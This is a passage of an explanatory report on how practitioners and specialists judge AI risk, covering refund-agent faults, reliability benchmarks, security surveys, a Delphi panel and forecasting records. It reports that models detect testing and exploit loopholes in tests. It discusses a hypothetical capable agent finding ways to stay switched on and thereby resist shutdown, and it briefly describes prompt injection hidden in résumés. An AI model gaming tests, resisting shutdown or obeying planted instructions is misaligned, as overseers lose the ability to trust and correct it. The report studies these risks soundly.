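A practitioner also needs to know which faults a review stops. If 18 of the shop's 20 daily faults cost $40 each and the other two cost $600 each, the shop loses $1,920 a day. A rule that holds every payment above $500 stops only 10% of the faults but prevents 63% of the loss, leaving $720. A clerk who catches all the small faults and misses the two large ones stops 90% of the faults, but the shop still loses $1,200.

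Srivastava and Sah argue that companies spend too much on better models and too little on oversight. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Because the formula multiplies the fault rate by the share of faults that cause harm, halving either one reduces the expected loss by the same amount, so the better investment is whichever costs less. In their scenarios for Knight Capital, better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, compared with $74 million for better oversight.

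A company has to record its near misses to use the formula. If the clerk cancels 18 bad refunds a day without telling anyone, her manager sees two complaints per thousand refunds and concludes that the agent is 99.8% accurate. He may then decide that the shop no longer needs the clerk, and without her all 20 bad refunds go out the next day.

Organisations don't always change anything, even after they notice a near miss. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, reported that 39% of the organisations in its survey had experienced an AI-related near miss involving data exposure. According to the report's text, 17% of those organisations changed nothing afterwards. However, its chart seems to give the 17% as a share of all respondents, which would mean that more than two in five of those that had a near miss changed nothing.

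### Four parts of reliability

The clerk's job is much easier if she knows which refunds to check. Suppose two agents each get 20 refunds in 1,000 wrong. One marks 50 as doubtful, including all 20 errors, so she has to check only those 50. The other makes its errors at random and sounds sure of every refund, so she has to check all 1,000.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general office-style tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline.

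| Part | Question about the refund agent | Result across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same request get the same outcome every time? | Low in all models |
| Robustness | Does it cope if a customer words the request differently or a tool times out? | Most coped with technical failures, but many still stumbled over new wording |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence tell the clerk when it is likely to be wrong? | Recent models' confidence matched their accuracy better, but on the general tasks it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
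| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much damage does that do? | The newest models broke far fewer rules |

To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the shop knows what to expect from both. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. It is far more useful than the agent that always fails, but the shop can't predict which customers will get a failed run.

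Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. The tests included only 26 customer-service tasks and used one software setup for each set of tasks, so the results may not apply to a particular company's agent. They are still relevant to the shop, because the most common violation in the customer-service tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

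Safety here means only the damage an agent does when it breaks a rule during ordinary work. The tests didn't include deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user didn't intend. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

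Their separate safety score has a milder version of the same problem. It multiplies how often an agent breaks rules by how serious the violations are, weighting severe violations at 1 and minor ones at 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A practitioner would want to see frequency and severity reported separately.

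How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its job. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reads its suggestions before acting on them. If the same agent sends refunds with nobody checking, every failure reaches a customer. Confident mistakes are a problem even when a person is watching. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. Of those surveyed, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that turned out to be wrong.

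### Small design choices

Some dangers begin with a design choice that doesn't look like a fault. A system that writes advertising copy can usefully invent some details, but a lawyer who asks for precedents needs real cases. For example, a South African legal team's AI research tool supplied non-existent case law for an urgent court filing.

That case comes from De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. The researchers asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for tasks they knew well, such as whether it should be imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. They then took 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database and used a language model to judge from news reports whether the system had shown the opposite of a trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would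 have happened without that mismatch. Such a mismatch contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84%). The researchers call this "misalignment", meaning a mismatch with what workers want rather than a system pursuing aims of its own.

In another case, an automated system that Amazon used to manage its Flex delivery drivers fired people based mainly on punctuality. Some lost their work because of traffic or bad weather. The system made quick, final decisions, whereas the human resources workers in the survey had wanted one that could explain its decisions and let people challenge them. A seemingly harmless preference for speed could become harmful when a driver tries to find out why he lost his job.

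The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The most common mismatch was between a "basic" system and a worker who wanted a "precise" one. It appeared in 59% of the cases where a task went wrong in this way, but almost any factual mistake fits that description. The study also has no comparison group. If 84% of the AI systems that never caused an incident have the same mismatches, then the mismatches don't explain why some systems do harm.

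De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers, though their counts (293 of 378) give 78%. They attributed a task to developers when a separate sample of 197 developers preferred a different trait from the one workers wanted. Those developers hadn't necessarily built any of the systems involved, so the result shows that developers and workers want different things, but not who caused a particular incident.

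An engineer can't judge a fault by its type alone, because an invented detail can be a joke in an advertisement but professional misconduct in a court filing.

### Common attacks and bigger worries

Practitioners don't necessarily worry most about the attacks they meet most often. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* reports on a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In the past year, 55% of them had encountered phishing messages written by AI, more than any other AI-related attack, but only about a quarter ranked phishing among their top concerns. Data leaking through commercial AI tools was a main concern for 49%, and the same share worried about staff trusting AI output that nobody had checked.

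Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects that the reaction is muted because phishing is familiar. He says employees regularly sit through phishing training, and filters catch many of the messages before anyone sees them. People may have stopped worrying because they are used to phishing, which could be a mistake, or because they have noticed that most attempts do no harm, which would be sensible. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, phishing is frequent but has a low probability of leading to harm. However, there may be no filter to catch a confidential file that an employee pastes into a chatbot.

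Frequency still matters somewhat, because leaks aren't rare either. More than half of the security professionals said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved AI tools. Only 11% worried about prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document to trick an AI system. Loukides thinks this is too low, and cites a study that found such hidden text in about 1% of résumés. But the study counted attempts, and the security professionals may have been thinking about how many succeed.

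The options in a questionnaire affect what people appear to fear. Darktrace, which sells protection against both phishing and data exposure, reports in *The Threat Landscape* that 50% of respondents named "hyper-personalized phishing" a top concern, more than any other option. The seven options in the chart were six kinds of attack and misuse by insiders, so respondents couldn't choose an accidental leak or a wrong answer from an AI. Data exposure came first, with 61%, on another question in the same survey of more than 1,500 professionals, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*.

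Believing in a threat doesn't necessarily change what people do about it. In a SANS survey, 95% of security leaders believed that attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had shifted their priorities to defend against it. Some of the others may be complacent, while some may think their existing defences will stop a malicious email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Who expects the blame?

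A fault can also become a danger to the person responsible for the system. UAI's *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives at large US organisations that the software company Workato commissioned in May 2026. Three in four believed that IT leaders would be held responsible if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Less than half as many would blame the supplier. Almost a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident, and nearly two-thirds expected one at their own company within 18 months.

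Many of them expect to be held responsible for systems they don't control. Six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. Workato sells a platform for controlling agents, so this finding suits its business, but other surveys have similar findings. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs, as described in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). It found that 69% worried about their own liability for incidents involving insiders, and most of their companies now count AI agents as insiders.

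Fear of blame can make people more careful, but it probably also draws their attention to harms that could end their careers, much as listed companies seem to warn mainly of harms that could cost them money. Firing a driver because of a punctuality score is unlikely to put any practitioner's job at risk. An Amazon engineer quoted in press coverage of the Flex case said that colleagues considered the programme a great success "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". Amazon and the drivers would probably judge that claim very differently.

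Blame also gives people a reason to keep quiet. More than a third of the executives in Workato's survey said their organisation would try to resolve a serious incident without disclosing it. If an engineer knows her bosses would rather not hear about a problem, she may well decide it was only a near miss.

Many organisations haven't settled who makes that decision. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser writes that one in eight of more than 300 security professionals said several leaders shared accountability for AI security, with no main owner. Another one in eight said their organisation hadn't yet established who was accountable.

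Written criteria would help, but they are often missing too. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 30% of organisations said that undefined risk acceptance was a major barrier to fixing security problems before release. These organisations had no explicit rule for which known flaws they would tolerate or who would answer for them. In the same survey, 53% of engineers recorded their agents' actions under their own identities, so if an agent deletes a customer's order, the log will show that the engineer did it.

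Companies sometimes decide that the danger is too great. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports that 76% of organisations in a survey by Aikido Security had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year. The figure counts cancelled launches and slightly tighter permissions alike, so it doesn't show how serious a problem had to be before a company acted.

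There is much less evidence about how employers and the media shape practitioners' ideas of harm. A paper at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society sets out a plan to study this but has no results. Some practitioners don't take their worries from dramatic headlines. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told IT Brew that the biggest incidents today come from agents with too much access and employees who trust what the agents do, not from "rogue AI systems".

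But practitioners do worry about things they haven't seen for themselves. ITPro also describes a survey by the security company CybaVerse, in which 86% of security professionals believed that systems like Anthropic's Claude Mythos would shorten the time hackers need to find and exploit flaws. Few of them are likely to have tested such a system, since CybaVerse's chief executive spoke of "some of the largest technology companies" having access. They probably formed their view from news reports, suppliers and colleagues, and from what they knew about how slowly their own companies fix flaws.

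## What do AI risk specialists expect, and how accurate have such forecasts been?

Researchers estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by asking many specialists and combining their answers, because there are no past cases to count.

### A panel of 272 specialists

The Delphi method combines experts' answers without letting the most famous expert decide the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines it as structured consensus among experts through repeated, anonymous feedback. Each expert answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasons without seeing their names, and can then change their own answer.

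Suppose three specialists put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 10% and 40%. If the one who answered 40% was counting financial losses while the others counted only deaths, the comments will probably reveal the difference, and the next round should bring the answers closer together. If all three meant the same thing but weighed the facts differently, another round can't show who is right.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare the 24 types of risk from the repository by Slattery and colleagues. The 272 panellists came from 37 countries. Each had spent at least two years in a relevant job or made at least three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 panellists completed them all. Between rounds, panellists saw charts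 of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it had no influence on the analysis.

For each risk in their own field, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by September 2030. "Substantial" harm includes 1 to 99 deaths, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or a $10 billion loss, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or something comparable. Panellists made these estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

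| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers a system's abilities, such as deceiving people or breaking into computers, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers release unsafe systems to stay ahead.

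These five risks narrowly had the highest average severity. Their averages run from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, about halfway between "substantial" and "severe". A ranking by chance of catastrophe would look different, since AI that pursues its own goals had about a 17% chance, well above false information. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance. Three of the risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

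Panellists expected pragmatic mitigations to more than halve the danger from competitive dynamics but to cut the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One panellist argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical fixes do little to change this. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so panellists may have had different measures in mind, such as a voluntary code or a licensing law.

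### What counts as a catastrophe?

A risk is catastrophic on this scale if it crosses the threshold for any one of ten kinds of harm, such as a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, a global loss of privacy or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Taken literally, the scale equates one death with $100,000. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

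The financial threshold may be the easiest to cross. The team first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some estimates already put current damage above that. One panellist who wrote about biased AI decisions thought that pragmatic measures alone would struggle to keep the cost of such decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, so unfair decisions about jobs, loans and insurance could add up to a catastrophe even if nobody died. Panellists gave one answer covering all ten kinds of harm, so the results don't show how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths. The higher threshold also left a gap in the scale, so someone who expects a $50 billion loss has to round it down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic".

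The percentages are averages of what people believe, and an average can be far from nearly everyone's answer. If seven panellists out of ten answered 2% and the other three answered 65%, the average would be about 21%, while the median (the middle answer) would be 2%. The panel did disagree sharply about how likely catastrophe is. The confidence intervals show how much the average might shift with a different set of panellists, not how close it is to the true probability.

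The figures also don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. The actual chance is probably between the two, since the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

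The panel's make-up may also have affected its ratings. Of the 227 panellists who stated what kind of organisation they worked for, 102 were at universities and 54 at other research organisations. Only 39 (17%) worked for companies, nine of them at firms that build the most advanced AI, so people who run refund agents had little say. Some panellists volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Panellists also rated only risks they knew well. Someone who studies cyberattacks knows more about them than most people, but may also find it unusually easy to imagine the worst.

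### Why forecasting tournaments gave lower numbers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) took part. The organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

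According to Saeri and colleagues, tournaments like this one have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,000 times as high, but the panel used a much lower threshold. The tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Covid-19, with more than seven million recorded deaths, would have passed the panel's threshold several times over but fallen far short of the tournament's.

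The definition probably explains much of the gap, but there are other differences. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the panel answered after three years of rapid progress. Superforecasters also tend to give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do. Nobody has asked both groups the same question at the same time using the panel's definition, so it isn't possible to say how much they actually disagree.

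Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those from forecasting platforms. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. But that is a wide margin, since 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

### Who is responsible, and who gets hurt?

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. For nearly every risk, users of AI and the people its decisions affect had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 out of 5. Developers mostly scored 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly scored 2. Among industries, the panel judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

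The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse. For nearly every risk, the panel gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It gave the people affected 2 or 3. In the story of the kettle, the woman waiting for her $60 would be among the most vulnerable, while the AI company and its regulators would carry more responsibility than she would. The panel assigned moderate to high responsibility to organisations that deploy AI, such as the shop.

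Ranking the AI company as most responsible for a wrong refund seems too lenient on the shop, which could have prevented the loss by holding large payments. That ranking makes more sense when a model helps strangers write malware, because no shop could fix that. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that, for the gravest risks, anything a deployer does would come too late or be too small in scale.

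Some panellists disagreed. One compared AI to knives and argued that if manufacturers were blamed for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another thought that cloud providers should bear more of the responsibility, because many developers switch on the bias checks that come with a platform and trust them.

The ratings combine whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. A regulator could score highly because it ought to act, and a developer because it built the system. The panel's answers therefore don't show who could reduce a risk most. They also can't be compared directly with Workato's survey, in which IT executives expected to be blamed more than their suppliers, because the executives were predicting blame rather than judging who should deal with the problem.

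### Overreliance, eighth and twentieth

In a separate question, all 272 panellists chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralisation, by 23.5%. The top figure is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received on average if everyone had picked three at random. The specialists agree that several things could go badly wrong, but they disagree about which are most concerning.

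Overreliance, meaning that people trust or depend on AI too much, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth in severity. One reason may be that everyone could pick it as a concern, but only the 111 panellists who claimed expertise in overreliance were eligible to rate its severity. Specialists in other fields may have picked it because they see it every day.

The severity scale may also miss much of the harm from overreliance. Its ten categories include property damage and breaches of privacy, but none covers loneliness, emotional dependence or the weakening of a doctor's judgement when software always answers first. A panellist who expected such harm to affect millions of people would have no obvious category for it. Likelihood may matter too, since people can reasonably worry more about a moderate harm they are sure will happen than about a disaster they consider unlikely. The low severity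 score is therefore weak evidence that overreliance is a minor problem.

### Evidence of different strength

The panel's percentages don't show how much evidence supports each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes that evidence for each risk. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers research published before December 2025.

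The summary grades the evidence in words rather than with scores:

| Risk | Evidence at the end of 2025 | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Well-documented harm | How common and how serious it is |
| Manipulation | AI text changes beliefs in experiments as well as human text can; some real use | Whether use will spread as systems improve |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
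| Biological and chemical weapons | Models give expert-level laboratory instructions | How much practical obstacles still hold people back |
| Unreliable output | Invented facts, faulty code, misleading advice | – |
| Loss of control | Systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas | Whether tests would reveal dangerous abilities |

Bengio and colleagues say there is now strong evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future systems, researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. A laboratory study can show that a model gives correct instructions for growing a dangerous organism, but it can't show whether a beginner could follow them in a garage.

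The entry on loss of control is compatible with the panel's 17% for AI that pursues its own goals, because the two cover different periods and outcomes. Bengio and colleagues were describing the systems of 2025, and by loss of control they mean that nobody has a clear way to regain it. The panel was looking ahead to 2030, and on its scale a misaligned system that people could still switch off would count as catastrophic if it had already cost $100 billion.

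Where the safety report and the Delphi study agree, their findings aren't fully independent, because six people, including two of the report's chapter leads, helped write both. Many of the Delphi study's authors also sat on its panel.

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The shop's engineer can let the agent run for a month, count the wrong refunds at $80 each and then change the rules, but nobody would want to learn about the risk of bioweapons by waiting for the harm to happen.

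In 2025, some AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. They had no proof that anyone would use the models that way. If nobody ever does, it may be because the safeguards prevented an attack or because nobody would have attempted one.

Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when someone is testing them, and that they find loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only during tests would make the evidence look more reassuring while the danger grew.

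### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

The best check on specialists' judgement would be a long list of old forecasts with known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On AI, participants erred by expecting too little progress.

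| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

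On average, experts had given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. About one in twelve events given a probability of 8.6% should happen, so one such event doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, but the same burst of progress lay behind all of them, so they may reflect one big mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

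The experts' better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general habit of expecting rapid change, rather than a better understanding of technology. The same tournament asked about climate technology, and there participants expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

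Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual participants didn't beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which gives some support to averaging a panel's answers, but even the combined forecasts didn't beat trend extrapolation. However, a method that does well when little changes may fail when change is sudden.

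The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Like the tournament's participants, its members have had to raise their expectations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. In another round of questions, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute asked how AI will affect AI research itself, because some experts believe that this could lead to an explosion of capabilities.

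Some of this panel's forecasts will be difficult to score. For these, members predict what percentage of the panel will choose each of several scenarios in December 2030 as the best match for what happened. A critical forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...*, points out that these predicted vote shares are not probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will pick the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. Even an accurate answer would show only that a panellist had correctly predicted colleagues' opinions.

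### From capabilities to catastrophe

The tournament's AI questions with known outcomes were about test scores and other signs of progress. Such progress, including a gold medal in mathematics, does no harm by itself. A new capability leads to catastrophe only if someone uses the system dangerously or it acts dangerously on its own, the safeguards fail, and the damage spreads far enough to cross the threshold.

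Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will be able to plan a major cyberattack by 2030, and a 2% chance that this ability, if it arrives, leads to catastrophe. Another gives 25% and 40%. If catastrophe requires the ability, their overall estimates are 1.8% and 10%. If the ability arrives by 2030, the first forecaster will look much more perceptive, but that doesn't show whether 2% or 40% was the better estimate. Whether the ability leads to catastrophe depends on criminals, defenders, regulators and luck, which a mathematics test doesn't measure.

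The tournament's results fit this reasoning. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how worried they were about the risks facing humanity by 2100. But accuracy on only 38 questions on mixed subjects is a rough measure of skill, so the institute could have missed a modest link.

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress increases the danger by giving institutions less time to prepare, but it may also reduce it by improving defences or prompting governments to act sooner. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still turn out to have been right about the risk of catastrophe, or even to have overestimated it.

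More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Delphi panel's five-year period also ends in September 2030, but a single period without a catastrophe will be only weak evidence about any one risk. For example, someone might think a particular catastrophe's true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the odds between the two views become 80 to 99, so that person should still give the 20% view a probability of about 45%.

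The 24 risks together offer a better test. On average, the panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 under business as usual, and the other six at least a 5% chance. The expected number of risks that do so is therefore at least 2.1, although one event could count under several of them. This number doesn't depend on how closely the risks are linked, unlike the chance of at least one catastrophe. If none of the 24 has crossed even the $100 billion threshold by then, and governments have done little to reduce the risks, the panel's averages will look too high.

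## How far do engineers, researchers and safety specialists disagree?

The Delphi panel included few engineers, and the surveys of companies included few safety specialists, so their results don't show how far the groups disagree. Measuring that requires asking everyone the same questions, which Field (2025) did on a small scale in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

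### One questionnaire for three groups

Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of roughly 10%. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship. The fellowship funded the study and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

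Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Share of all who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
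| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
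| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

Safety researchers differ more from academics and industry than those two groups differ from each other. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers average 1.7 points below academics, while industry averages 0.3 points above academics. On the off switch, industry is slightly closer to safety researchers than academics are.

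The groups were very small. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers and 16.3% worked in industry, or about 10 and 18 of the 111. The real numbers were probably smaller, because those percentages fit a sample of 86 much better and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Every safety average is also a whole number divided by seven, and every industry average is a whole number divided by 14, which suggests groups of about those sizes. If one of seven safety researchers had strongly agreed that the risks are overstated instead of strongly disagreeing, the group's average would have been 2.14 instead of 1.57, still more than a point from the academics' average. The gap between academics and industry could easily be chance.

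How Field found the safety researchers matters more than how many there were. People who join a safety fellowship probably thought the risk was serious before they applied, and they may not think like specialists with ten years' experience. The industry group is also hard to interpret because it combines engineers with researchers, so the online shop's engineer would be grouped with someone who trains new models at OpenAI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that this hides a real difference. In interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, academics were more sceptical than researchers at the most advanced AI companies that AI could set off explosive growth in its own abilities. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

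Respondents to Field's survey also agreed on a good deal. Overall, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% said safety work often wastes time. Industry respondents disagreed slightly more strongly than safety researchers did with the claim that safety work often wastes time.

Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone could sensibly do so if they put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and had just read an estimate of 50% in a headline.

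### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field also found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expect future AIs to have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. They would like AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people think of future AI as more like a new species than software. They expect advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

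Someone in the first cluster would say that a refund agent that overpays customers has a bug, and that the shop can turn it off until an engineer fixes it. Someone in the second might agree about today's agent but worry about a far more capable successor. An agent can't send refunds while it is off, so one that is very good at pursuing its goal may find ways to stay on. Specialists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival, as a means to those goals.

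The beliefs form clusters, but the respondents don't divide neatly into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold a mixture of the two views. The academics' average on the off switch, 2.93, is almost exactly the middle of the scale. The three groups gave similar ratings to the idea that self-preservation drives will emerge, though it is central to the "agent" view. They disagreed much more about whether people could still turn such a system off.

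Opinions about the off switch also vary with whether people want AGI. Those who would like AGI soon rated the statement 3.4 on average, and those who think nobody should ever build it rated it 1.8. Confidence in the off switch may make people keener on AGI, or people who want AGI may be more willing to believe they can control it.

Field then tested whether reading could change anyone's mind. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again:

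- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that focuses on other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a control because it didn't mention AGI or extinction

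Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected that what they had read was drama without evidence or naive extrapolation from a graph.

The experiment is too small to show that the two worldviews are robust, although Field takes the result as support for that idea. With about 22 readers per text, it could have detected only a large change. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and few people would change their view of a whole technology in that time, even if the argument was good.

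### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

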